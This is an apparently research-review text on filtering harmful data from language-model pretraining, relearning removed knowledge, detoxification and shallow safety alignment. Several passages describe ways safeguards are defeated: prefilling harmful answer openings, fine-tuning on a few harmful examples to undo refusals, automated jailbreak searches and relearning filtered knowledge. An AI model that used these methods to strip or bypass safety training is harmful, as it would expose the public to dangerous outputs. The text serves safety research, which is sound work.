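They expressed the damage as a compute slowdown. They measured the filtered model's loss on medical text, which is how badly it predicts that text, and estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to match it. For their largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and more than 7,000-fold for token filtering. The token-filtered model therefore predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computation.

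The 7,000-fold figure is probably rough. The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and training data grew in proportion to size, so computation varied about 900-fold. Reaching 7,000 would mean extending the trend well below the smallest model. But the difference between the two kinds of filter is too large to be an artifact of that extrapolation.

The models' answers to health questions show more clearly what knowledge was missing. One question was how adults get botulism. The unfiltered model's answer was food contaminated with a particular bacterium. The document-filtered model's answer was also contaminated food, but with *Salmonella* and other germs that don't cause botulism. The answer from one of the token-filtered models was bullying, peer pressure and social media.

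A compute slowdown measures how far the filtered model is behind the unfiltered one. Catching up can take much less training than the slowdown suggests, because the filtered model has already learned English, chemistry and how scientific papers are organized. To measure how much training this takes, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the filtered models on medical papers until they predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. They also tested RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a model's internal activity towards random noise when it processes text on the target subject.

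At 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model to catch up, and the model with medical tokens hidden needed 13 times as many. Recovery therefore took roughly nine times as many tokens after token filtering as after document filtering, which is a substantial difference but much smaller than the one between 30 and 7,000.

Token filtering removes less harmless text than document filtering, but what it removes by mistake seems to be harder to restore through later training. Rathi and Radford estimate that about half the tokens in the documents their document filter flagged as medical were not medical, and token filtering would have kept those.

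### Catching up after two or three steps

Glarou and Jaggi repeated the medical experiment with a stricter document filter, which removed the fifth of the training text that a classifier rated most medical. The filter caught 99% of medical documents in a test set, but only 45% of the documents it flagged were medical.

They then compared four models of about 1 billion parameters each, all trained on about 20 billion tokens. One had document filtering alone, one had token filtering, and a third had document filtering followed by RMU. The fourth used the removed documents during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary steps, it took one step in the opposite direction on a batch of medical text, which made it worse at predicting that text. They call this suppression.

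| Model | Tokens of medical papers needed to match the unfiltered model's loss | Relative to document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million | 20.4 |

Unlearning after pretraining made the removed knowledge only slightly harder to recover, while suppression made it much harder. Token filtering made less difference than in Rathi and Radford's study, perhaps because the two teams used different model sizes, filter settings and training methods.

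Adding suppression to a filter that makes mistakes is risky. If the classifier wrongly flags a harmless document and the developer uses it for suppression, the model misses the document and is also trained against it. Glarou and Jaggi point out this danger and limited it by suppressing only the documents that the classifier was most confident about, 94% of which were medical. The hospital guide would probably still be suppressed, since it is clearly medical.

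Even so, catching up took very little training in every case. The document-filtered model needed 100,000 tokens, about as much text as a short novel. At 40,960 tokens per training step, that is two or three steps. Larger models also caught up more easily. The smallest model, with 113 million parameters, needed 130,000 tokens, which was more than the largest model needed and about twelve times as large a share of its pretraining.

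Compare this with the biology experiment:

$$\frac{0.10\ \text{million}}{20\ \text{billion}} = 0.0005\% \qquad\qquad \frac{305\ \text{million}}{550\ \text{billion}} \approx 0.055\%$$

The biology models in *Deep Ignorance* trained on about 3,000 times as many tokens of the missing subject as Glarou and Jaggi's models did, or about 110 times as many relative to the size of pretraining, and still didn't catch up. Several differences between the experiments could have contributed to this result, but the most important is probably that Glarou and Jaggi measured catching up by how well a model predicts text, while *Deep Ignorance* used exam questions.

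### Why text prediction recovers before answers

For models of up to 521 million parameters, Glarou and Jaggi measured the loss on correct answers to medical questions, both before fine-tuning and when each filtered model first matched the unfiltered one on medical papers. The figures below show how much worse the 521-million-parameter filtered models were than the unfiltered model, with zero meaning full recovery.

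| Model | Extra loss on medical answers before fine-tuning | Extra loss after matching the unfiltered model on medical papers |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.37 | 1.54 |
| Token filtering | 2.64 | 2.34 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 5.35 | 1.63 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 5.33 | 2.32 |

The document-filtered model had fully recovered by one measure and become slightly worse by the other. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, an extra loss of 1.54 means the model gave each token of a correct answer about a fifth of the probability that the unfiltered model gave it ($e^{-1.54} \approx 0.21$).

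RMU's extra loss, by contrast, fell from 5.35 to 1.63 after only 0.16 million tokens, nearly back to its level with document filtering alone. The fine-tuning had undone the unlearning but had not restored what the filter removed.

The mismatch between the two measures is a finding, but the experiment doesn't establish its cause. The following explanation is an inference. Loss on a medical paper is an average over every token in it, and most of those tokens are ordinary English, statistics, section headings and common technical words. Suppose that a passage has 500 tokens, and that five of them state a dose. If a model that knows the dose gives each of those five tokens a probability of 1/2, and a model that doesn't gives them 1/100, then the ignorant model's average loss is higher by

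$$\frac{5 \times \ln(50)}{500} \approx 0.04$$

The model that hasn't learned the dose can close the entire loss gap by giving each of the other 495 tokens about 4% more probability. A few pages of medical papers could easily teach it enough about how such papers are written to do that. It would then match the other model's loss without having learned the dose.

The sizes of the gaps support this explanation, because the filtered model had much less to recover on medical papers than on medical answers. Before fine-tuning, the 521-million-parameter filtered model's extra loss was 0.23 on the papers and 1.37 on the answers.

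The comparison also favors the filtered model because only that model received further training on research papers. Both models had already trained on educational web pages, but neither had trained specifically on papers, so part of the apparent recovery may just reflect the filtered model adapting to the format. A fairer test would train both models on the same papers and check whether the gap between them closes.

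Some of the rise from 1.37 to 1.54 is probably unrelated to medicine. The document-filtered model also got worse at answering questions on biology (from 0.42 to 0.66) and general subjects (from 0.06 to 0.15), so a few large steps on research papers may have disrupted its ability to answer questions of any kind. More careful training might avoid this. Such disruption wouldn't explain the much larger gap that existed before fine-tuning.

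The low figure of 0.10 million tokens is therefore weak evidence that facts can be restored with little training. The same problem affects Rathi and Radford's retraining results and Shilov and colleagues' biology experiment, which also measured loss on text.

### What a developer can do that an attacker can't

The biology result may be too pessimistic about restoring removed knowledge, because the experiment imitated an attacker with a finished model and a limited collection of papers. A developer repairing their own mistake has more resources.

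The developer has the documents that the filter removed. In *Deep Ignorance*, the strict word list removed 8.4% of about 410 million pretraining documents, or about 35 million. That is roughly 1,400 times the number of papers in the relearning experiment. Many of the removed documents would have little to do with biological threats, and those are the ones the developer wants back.

The developer also doesn't need to restore everything. After building a more precise classifier, they can run it over only the deleted documents and keep the dangerous ones out. *Deep Ignorance* trained one version of its model with a much more lenient classifier setting, which removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents. With that setting, the developer could restore nearly nine tenths of what the word list deleted. If a document is useful except for one dangerous paragraph, the developer could restore it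 with that paragraph hidden, as in token filtering.

The developer can do all this in midtraining. A midtraining run of 50 billion tokens, like the one in *Deep Ignorance*, can include a hundred times as much biology as the relearning experiment used, along with plenty of general text to protect the model's other abilities. It also starts from a learning rate 15 times as high, so each step can change the model more. Stability AI repaired its image generator in much the same way.

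*Deep Ignorance* reports an experiment close to this kind of repair, though no published experiment tests exactly this on a language model. The team used two filters, a word list alone and the same list with a classifier that restores harmless documents, and trained a model with each combination of them across the two stages of training. The table gives the models' scores on MMLU, where the unfiltered model scored 44.9%.

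| | Word list alone in midtraining | Classifier review in midtraining |
|---|---|---|
| Word list alone in pretraining | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Classifier review in pretraining | 43.2% | 43.9% |

Putting harmless documents back in midtraining (50 billion tokens) raised the score by 1.6 points in one case and 0.7 in the other. Putting them back in pretraining (500 billion tokens) didn't raise it. In the best case, a model trained without these documents throughout pretraining recovered nearly all of the lost points during midtraining. The biothreat scores stayed low in all four models.

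These results are encouraging for a developer who has removed too much, but the differences are small and the team trained each model only once. The table suggests that restoring documents in both stages is worse than restoring them only in the second, which would be odd if it were a real effect, so some of the variation must be chance. MMLU scores are also very weak evidence about a model's knowledge of rare facts such as antidote doses.

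Rathi and Radford also expect that a developer could restore filtered content fairly efficiently, while an attacker would find it expensive. They base this on an experiment in which they filtered out medical text only after the first 40% of pretraining. Starting late made the filter about ten times less effective, so 40% of the medical text was enough to teach much of what the full amount would have. But those models saw the medical text early, and a developer making a repair has to add it late. Filtering out medical text at first and restoring it towards the end would be a much better test.

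### Teaching new facts after pretraining

Research on adding facts to finished models gives a better idea of what restoring the hospital guide would involve, because the researchers test whether the model can answer questions. They mainly found that the form of the training text matters a great deal.

Training on questions and answers alone is a poor way to restore removed knowledge. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, sorted factual questions by whether a model could already answer them, then fine-tuned it on mixtures with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer questions whose answers it already knew. Once it had learned them, it gave more false answers to other questions, including ones it had previously answered correctly, and the number of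 these errors rose in proportion to the number of unknown facts learned.

A plausible explanation is that these examples teach the model to state an answer even when it has no basis for one. If so, a developer who adds 50 questions and answers about antidotes in post-training might get a model that answers those 50 correctly but makes up antidote doses for every other poison, which would be worse than a model that answers "I don't know." Gekhman and colleagues found that stopping the training early avoided most of the harm, but by then the model had learned few of the new facts.

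Training on the documents themselves can also fail if there are only a few of them. *Synthetic Continued Pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) tried to teach an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model the contents of 265 articles and stories totaling 1.3 million tokens. Without access to the texts during the test, the model answered 39.5% of multiple-choice questions about them correctly before continued pretraining on the texts and 38.2% afterward.

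Yang and colleagues then had a language model list the people, places and ideas in each text and write many new passages about how they related to one another. This turned 1.3 million tokens into 455 million. Continued pretraining on these passages raised the score to 56.2%. The new passages added no information to the originals, so the model had needed to see the same facts stated in more ways.

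This may help explain why the biology models didn't catch up, since they were trained on each paper twice in the same words. *Deep Ignorance* had rewritten the papers as lectures, articles and exams to train its classifier, but didn't use these rewrites in the relearning experiment. With them, the models might have needed less training to recover the knowledge, although nobody has tested this.

In 2025, Lin, Berges and colleagues took the method further in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*. Their model devised its own ways to study each document, such as paraphrasing it or quizzing itself, and then trained on the results. It correctly answered 66% of a set of difficult factual questions with answers in Wikipedia, about four times the score of a model fine-tuned on the plain documents. A developer can therefore teach a finished model many facts by generating enough text. To cover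 all of Wikipedia, the researchers generated 1 trillion tokens, an amount comparable to a pretraining dataset.

Learning new facts can also affect a model's answers on unrelated subjects. *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025) found that after learning a surprising fact, a model sometimes repeated the fact's key word in such answers. The more unexpected the word was before training, the more this happened. This is a concern for a filtered model because a subject's whole vocabulary may be unexpected to it. The researchers reduced the effect by at least half, partly by rewriting the text to lead up to the surprising word more gradually.

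Restoring one hospital guide therefore seems easy if the developer knows that it is missing. A guide of 10,000 tokens, expanded 350-fold as in Yang and colleagues' experiment, would come to 3.5 million tokens, very little compared with a midtraining run. Restoring a whole field would be harder, because the developer would need either the original documents, which already state the important facts in many ways, or a very large amount of generated text.

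### Restoring knowledge without training

A developer can also supply the missing document through retrieval, without changing the model. A search tool finds passages relevant to a question, and the system adds them to the prompt.

*Deep Ignorance* provides the most direct evidence that filtered models can use removed knowledge when it is supplied in the prompt. In its test, filtered models nearly matched the unfiltered model once they had the relevant abstract in the prompt. The *Deep Ignorance* blog post suggests that they fell slightly short because the best answers may draw on both the abstract and what the model learned in training.

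The test made retrieval look easier than it is. Every prompt included the right passage and nothing misleading or contradictory, and the researchers had asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer from the abstract. A doctor treating a poisoned patient might describe the symptoms without naming the poison, and a model that had never learned which poisons cause those symptoms might not know what to search for.

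Still, retrieval compares well with training. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the original Llama model got about 60% of the questions right when it could search the texts, compared with 56% for the model trained on 455 million generated tokens. Doing both gave about 63%. Retrieval also uses no training tokens, and the developer can correct an outdated dose by editing one document. But every question requires a search and a longer prompt, and anyone who runs the model without the database doesn't get the restored knowledge.

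Retrieval may work less well after token filtering. Rathi and Radford found that when a question contained medical words, their filtered models used those words too, but almost always wrongly. A model that has barely trained on the words "atropine" or "seizure" may not understand much of a guide that relies on them. This is only a guess, because the researchers tested small models and didn't give them passages to read.

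The two kinds of repair can also interfere with each other. When *Deep Ignorance* added circuit breaking to its filtered models, the models stopped answering the biology questions correctly even with the abstract in the prompt. This is useful against someone who supplies a dangerous paper. But a developer who applies circuit breaking because the filter missed the gardening thread could end up with a model that also can't use the hospital guide when it is supplied in the prompt.

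## Whether removing harmful text makes behavior harder to train

A filter that removes too much may take out useful facts, and it may also take out abuse that a model needs to read to learn to avoid it. Wu and the Llama 2 team suspected something like this. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the model trained with extra documents about misbehaving AI behaved better after post-training than the one trained without them. If the same is true of abuse, removing every abusive page would make later safety training harder, and a developer might do better to keep some of those pages.

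### Recognizing abuse after a toxicity filter

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* gave an early reason for concern, since the models trained on heavily filtered text were the worst at identifying toxic text. The researchers had fine-tuned every model on labeled examples of toxic text before testing it, but this didn't make up for what the filter had removed.

The filters also affected performance on subjects unrelated to abuse. The strictest one removed 39% of the web text and lowered average performance on question answering by 2.7%. The researchers note that having less data may explain the drop, but a quality filter that removed 54% of the same text raised performance by 0.7%, so the amount of text can't be all that matters. Some of the loss may come from removing the kind of writing that toxicity classifiers flag. In another dataset in the study, books scored unusually high for both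 toxicity and quality, so a strict toxicity filter would probably delete many good novels.

But recognizing abuse is a different skill from avoiding it, so a model that is poor at labeling insults could still be easy to train to stop writing them.

### Adding 4chan posts to pretraining

Li and colleagues tested whether toxic text in pretraining makes a model easier to detoxify. They started with C4, a web dataset already filtered to remove toxic text, and added posts from the anonymous forum 4chan, which they treated as almost entirely toxic. They trained 1-billion-parameter models, two for each mix, with 4chan making up 0% to 25% of the data in five-point steps. They kept the amount of C4 text the same, so the total rose from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens.

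They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The simplest was a prompt asking for respectful answers. Another was steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from toxicity while it writes, without changing its parameters. They also used general-purpose data for supervised fine-tuning and preference training. An automatic classifier rated the models' continuations of 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of unfinished sentences that tend to draw out toxic endings. Scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is better.

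| Treatment after pretraining | ToxiGen, clean data | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean data | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

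Without any treatment, the model trained on 4chan data was clearly more toxic than the clean model. After each treatment, it was the less toxic of the two. The difference was largest with steering and preference training. Preference training lowered the 4chan model's ToxiGen score by 22 points and the clean model's by 2.5.

The 4chan model started 8 points worse on ToxiGen, but supervised fine-tuning on ordinary instruction examples removed the whole difference and left it ahead by less than 2 points. That advantage gives little reason to add toxic text, though the result is good news for a developer whose filter has missed some.

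Li and colleagues also attacked the models with an automated search for strings of text that get a model to comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack worked about 80% of the time on both models. With strong steering, it worked 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the 4chan model. That is a difference of 15 out of 200 requests, which is much weaker evidence than the toxicity scores.

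### Why toxic text might help

The proposed explanation is that a model trained on more toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly. Concepts often correspond to directions in a model's internal activity. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. If the direction for toxicity overlaps with the one for religion, pushing the model away from toxicity also changes how it writes about religion.

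Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept $i$ as its largest overlap with any other concept:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Here $v_i$ is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1. The measure is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them.

They studied this in a toy model with only four dimensions. It trained on sequences from three simple random processes, each of which could produce four distinct sequences, so it had 12 things to represent. With $N = 12$ directions in $M = 4$ dimensions, some overlap is unavoidable, and the most entangled direction must score at least

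$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}} = \sqrt{\frac{8}{44}} \approx 0.43$$

In practice, the typical score was about 0.8. When one of the three processes was made rarer in the training data, its sequences became more entangled than the others, and the gap closed as more of its data was put back. By analogy, toxicity would be the rare process in a filtered corpus.

For the 1-billion-parameter models, the researchers used a slightly different measure: how accurately simple classifiers could tell toxic statements from harmless ones using the activity of individual attention heads, the components that pass information between words. These classifiers were about 1 percentage point more accurate on average in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the clean one. This difference is small, but the 4chan model also had more heads whose classifiers were very accurate, which matters because steering acts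 on only the 30 best heads.

This shows that toxicity was easier to detect, but not that its direction overlapped less with others. If it did overlap less, steering should have done less damage to the model's other abilities. But strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss on ordinary web text by 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the clean model. The 4chan model did better when the two models ended up about equally toxic. Weak steering brought it to 16.3 on ToxiGen with a loss of 2.65, while the clean model needed strong steering to reach 19.8, with a loss of 2.88. So the 4chan model offered a better trade-off, though perhaps because steering affected it more strongly rather than more precisely.

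*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports that models form clearer linear representations of factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital, when the related terms appear together more often in pretraining. This is independent evidence for the general mechanism, but it also suggests that the mechanism isn't specific to behavior.

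### What the 4chan result means for a filter's errors

The clean model is a fairly realistic stand-in for one with a strict filter, since many developers have trained on C4, but the 4chan models represent a filter that missed some documents less realistically. 4chan has a distinctive style, which could make toxicity easier for a model to isolate. The documents a filter misses are more likely to look harmless, like a polite article with a contemptuous paragraph near the end.

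The experiment also used far more toxic text than a filter would be likely to miss. The smallest amount of 4chan data that Li and colleagues tested was 5%, and they recommend finding the best amount by experiment. After preference training, the ToxiGen score fell from 38.9 with no 4chan data to 33.9 at 5% and 26.9 at 15%, then rose to 29.3 at 20%. In Meta's unfiltered Llama 2 corpus, only about 0.2% of documents counted as toxic. If the benefit grows in proportion to the amount up to 5%, then 0.2% would lower the score by about 0.2 points, and the smaller share that a filter missed would lower it by even less. The experiment therefore supports adding toxic text on purpose more than it supports using a filter that misses a lot.

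It may not apply to larger models either. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of training has little capacity for a rare concept. Trillions of training tokens would include many insults even if they made up a tiny fraction of the data, and that might be enough for a larger model to represent toxicity adequately.

### Replacing harmful text with rewritten text

A model can learn about abuse from text that isn't itself abusive. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared filtering out harmful documents with filtering them out and adding rewritten versions. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on educational web pages, code and mathematics, and used two classifiers to give each document a harm score from 0 to 5.

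Their strictest filter kept only documents that scored 0, a demanding standard because the scoring instructions allowed 1 point for mild profanity and 2 for medical advice without a disclaimer. The researchers used the higher of the two classifiers' scores because they cared most about catching harmful text, and accepted that this would flag more harmless documents. Some of the models they tried and rejected as classifiers were much worse, including one that gave an article about motorized sunglasses a 4 for suggesting self-harm and radiation exposure.

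They then added three kinds of artificial text in turn. A language model rewrote documents that scored 1 to 3 as educational text. For example, a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. The model turned documents that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. Finally, it turned those dialogues into articles about ethics.

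All the models received the same safety training and afterward complied with almost no harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned them on grade-school math and tested them again.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded after mathematics fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| All documents | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten documents added | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues also added | 25.1% |
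| Articles about ethics also added | 20.0% in the text, 23.0% in the chart |

Filtering alone made the model slightly less safe than not filtering, which fits Maini and colleagues' view that a model has to understand harmful behavior to avoid it. But they report the filtered model's result only after the mathematics training, so it isn't clear whether filtering made safety training less effective initially or only easier to undo. The 5-point gap could also be partly due to chance.

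The improvement from the added text is larger and matters more in practice. It suggests that a developer can filter strictly without the main behavioral drawback if they replace what the filter removes. The rewriting takes a lot of work (the researchers generated about 100 billion tokens) and may lose some facts. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), the model trained on unfiltered data scored 35.2% on a trivia test, the filtered model 34.6%, and the model trained with rewritten documents 33.0%. These differences are small, but they give no sign that rewriting restored facts the filter had removed.

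Most of the added text combined descriptions of harm with explanations of what was wrong with it, so the experiment can't show which part helped. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) offer some evidence in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They made copies of a partly trained 1-billion-parameter model and trained each on 500 million more tokens of a different kind of text, equal to about 1% of the model's earlier training text. One copy trained on harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers and criticisms of them. Another trained on discussions of how AI systems should behave, which contained more explicit refusals. All the copies then had the same post-training.

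After supervised fine-tuning, the copy that had read the harmful scenarios was no more likely to refuse harmful requests than the one that had read ordinary web pages. The difference appeared during preference training on UltraFeedback, the same general dataset that had reduced toxicity in Li and colleagues' experiment but here made the models refuse fewer harmful requests. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 points for the copy with web pages and by 24.0 points for the copy with harmful scenarios. The discussions of good behavior gave no consistent protection. Concrete bad examples therefore seem to help in a way that refusals and statements of principle don't, at least when criticism accompanies the examples, since no copy read harmful text without it.

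The copy with harmful scenarios also refused more harmless requests. The benefit depended on how much of the training data the scenarios made up. When Lu and colleagues gave the same 500 million tokens to a model already trained on 4 trillion, the protection shrank to about half a point. If the text has to make up about 1% of training, that model would need 40 billion tokens of it. That is a lot to write, but it would fit into a midtraining run, and the text worked best when it came last. A developer who has filtered out too many examples of bad behavior could therefore plausibly put them back late in training.

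### When filtering made refusals easier to teach

Rathi and Radford got the opposite result from one of their medical filters, which replaced each medical word or phrase in the training text with a placeholder. They fine-tuned 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse health questions in a single sentence while answering other requests normally. They repeated this with three random seeds and tested the models on new questions. The model trained on the filtered text refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable increase in refusals of other requests.

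The other filtered models didn't have this advantage. One had the medical words in its pretraining input but was never trained to predict them, and it refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained with whole medical documents removed did worst, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

The document-filtered model did better when the researchers trained the models to produce a single special symbol instead of a written refusal, and was then only slightly behind the unfiltered model. Some of its difficulty may therefore have been in writing the refusal rather than in recognizing medical questions.

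These results fit Rathi and Radford's explanation that a model can learn to refuse a subject by detecting unfamiliar words. Medical words were unfamiliar only to the model that had trained with placeholders. The second model had seen them in context, and the third had probably seen many of them in documents that weren't mainly about medicine.

### Whether facts and behavior explain the conflict

The hypothesis that filtering works differently for facts and behavior seems to explain some of the disagreement, but it can't explain all of it. Li and colleagues added text that teaches bad behavior, and their models became easier to detoxify. Maini and colleagues filtered such text out, and their model complied with slightly more harmful requests after further training. Rathi and Radford removed text that teaches facts, and one of their models became easier to train. But refusal training worked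 worse after they used a document filter, even though that filter also removed facts. This result is more relevant to most developers, because most harm filters remove whole documents.

The experiments also measured different things. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* tested whether models could recognize toxic text, and Li and colleagues mainly tested how toxic the models' writing was. Rathi and Radford tested whether a model would refuse every question on a subject, which is an easier task. A chatbot asked about religion has to answer without mocking anyone, and an insulting answer can use mostly the same words as a respectful one. The model has to tell the two apart, and it may do that better if it has read both.

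A weapons filter could cause the same problem, even though it removes facts. Its developer wants the model to refuse a question about extracting a poison but answer one about the antidote. A model that has read little about poisons might struggle to tell those two questions apart, just as Rathi and Radford's filtered models struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. Training it to refuse the first question could then make it refuse the second too.

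## Whether post-training fixes last as long as changes made in pretraining

Safety training can stop a model from explaining how to extract a poison, but this fix is much less useful if later fine-tuning undoes it. How long it lasts depends partly on what safety training changes inside the model. In 2024, three research teams using different methods found that it changes surprisingly little. Later work has confirmed some of their findings and corrected others.

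### Shallow alignment

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. They call this shallow safety alignment. They compared chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma with their base models.

The chat models' refusals began in very similar ways. Given 330 harmful requests, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model began 96% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers then gave the same requests to the base models, which had no safety training, with and without supplying the opening words of the reply. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests without a supplied opening, and to 2.1% when its reply had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the Gemma base model, the same opening reduced the rate from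 85.4% to 1.0%. Pretraining data contains many refusals, and a base model continues one in the usual way, so safety training could succeed just by making a refusal the most likely opening.

To see whether it had done this, the team took a harmful answer to each request and compared the two models' predictions of the next token at every position in the answer. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

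$$D_k = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big) = \sum_v \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the part of the harmful answer before position $k$, and $v$ runs over every possible next token. The two $\pi$ terms are the probabilities that the chat model and the base model assign to that token. Suppose a reply could open in only two ways, and the chat model refuses 96% of the time and the base model 10%. Then $D_1 = 0.96 \ln(0.96/0.10) + 0.04 \ln(0.04/0.90) \approx 2.05$. The divergence is 0 at any position where the two models assign the same probabilities.

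The measured divergence was much higher at the first few positions than later on. Once a harmful answer is under way, then, the chat model continues it much as the base model would. Training can still make the complete answer $h$ very unlikely, because its probability is a product:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

If the first factor is close to zero, so is the product, even if training leaves the second factor alone.

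Ordinary training gives a model little reason to do more than open with a refusal. In supervised fine-tuning, people write the example answers, and nobody naturally writes one that gives two steps of a dangerous procedure and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded for its own replies, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a half-finished harmful answer to penalize.

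A model with shallow alignment is easily made to give harmful answers. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the Llama 2 chat model continued with harmful content 42% of the time. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps, and the first few tokens of its answers changed most.

Fine-tuning on harmless data did less damage, and the amount depended on the dataset and the model. Training on summaries of conversations raised the Llama 2 chat model's rate to 23.4%, database queries raised it to 15.4%, and grade-school mathematics raised it to only 3.3%. The Gemma chat model stayed below 3% in all three cases. Many studies of durability fine-tune on mathematics, which may be one of the milder tests, although it undid much of the safety training of the small models in *Safety Pretraining*.

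### Deeper fixes

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues proposed training on examples that people don't naturally write. Each example pairs a harmful request with a refusal, and in half of them the refusal comes abruptly after the first 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on 256 of these examples, along with ordinary requests that kept its other behavior steady.

| Test | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
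|---|---|---|
| Reply starts with 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Reply starts with 40 tokens of a harmful answer | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automated search for text that defeats refusals | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Unusual settings for choosing each token | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model diverged more from the base model at later positions, as intended, and its score for general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. It also lost less of its safety training during harmless fine-tuning. But fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo the repair, so a deeper fix doesn't necessarily last.

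A shallow fix can also last if someone protects it. In another experiment, the team penalized large changes to the first five tokens during fine-tuning. Training on 100 harmful examples then raised the rate of harmful answers to 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning. For the conversation summaries, the rates were 3.2% and 23.4%, and the summaries were nearly as good. Performance fell more in mathematics, where the Llama 2 model got 37.4% of problems right instead of 41.7%. This protection works only when the person running the fine-tuning chooses to use it. In Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, Prateek Mittal, one of the researchers, calls deep alignment necessary but not sufficient.

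Research since then has mostly confirmed that ordinary safety training is shallow, and some of it offers explanations. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that the training signal concentrates on early tokens whichever method the developer uses, partly because early tokens influence every later prediction. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves that once a harmful answer is long enough, the base model is already so likely to continue it that training barely changes the later predictions.

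Other results suggest that developers can avoid the problem by training differently. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that preference training in stages suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens by 9.0 on its measure, compared with 3.3 for the standard method. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses the request and commits to a decision before replying, and the effect of training is spread across that assessment.

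*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also qualifies the view that post-training has only shallow effects. The further a harmful reply has gone, the more clearly the model's internal activity indicates harm. The signal is strongest when the researchers insert the tokens that normally introduce an assistant's turn. A model can therefore detect harm deep into a reply and still continue, and a developer running the model could use that signal to stop the reply.

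### What preference training leaves in place

Qi and colleagues looked at what models write. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked inside GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters. Each layer of such a model has thousands of units called neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the model's running representation of the text, scaled by how strongly the text activates it:

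$$\text{output}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(x \cdot k_i)$$

Here $x$ is the representation, $k_i$ determines what neuron $i$ responds to, $v_i$ is the vector the neuron adds, and $\sigma$ is a function that keeps $m_i$ near zero unless $x$ matches $k_i$ well. The researchers found neurons whose vectors made insults and obscenities more likely, and selected the 128 most closely tied to toxicity.

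They then used direct preference optimization, a common form of preference training, on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. On prompts that tend to draw out abuse, the model's average toxicity fell from 0.453 to 0.208 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the toxic vectors had hardly changed. Small adjustments throughout the earlier layers had shifted $x$ so that it activated the toxic neurons less. When the researchers made seven of those neurons more sensitive, toxicity rose back to 0.458.

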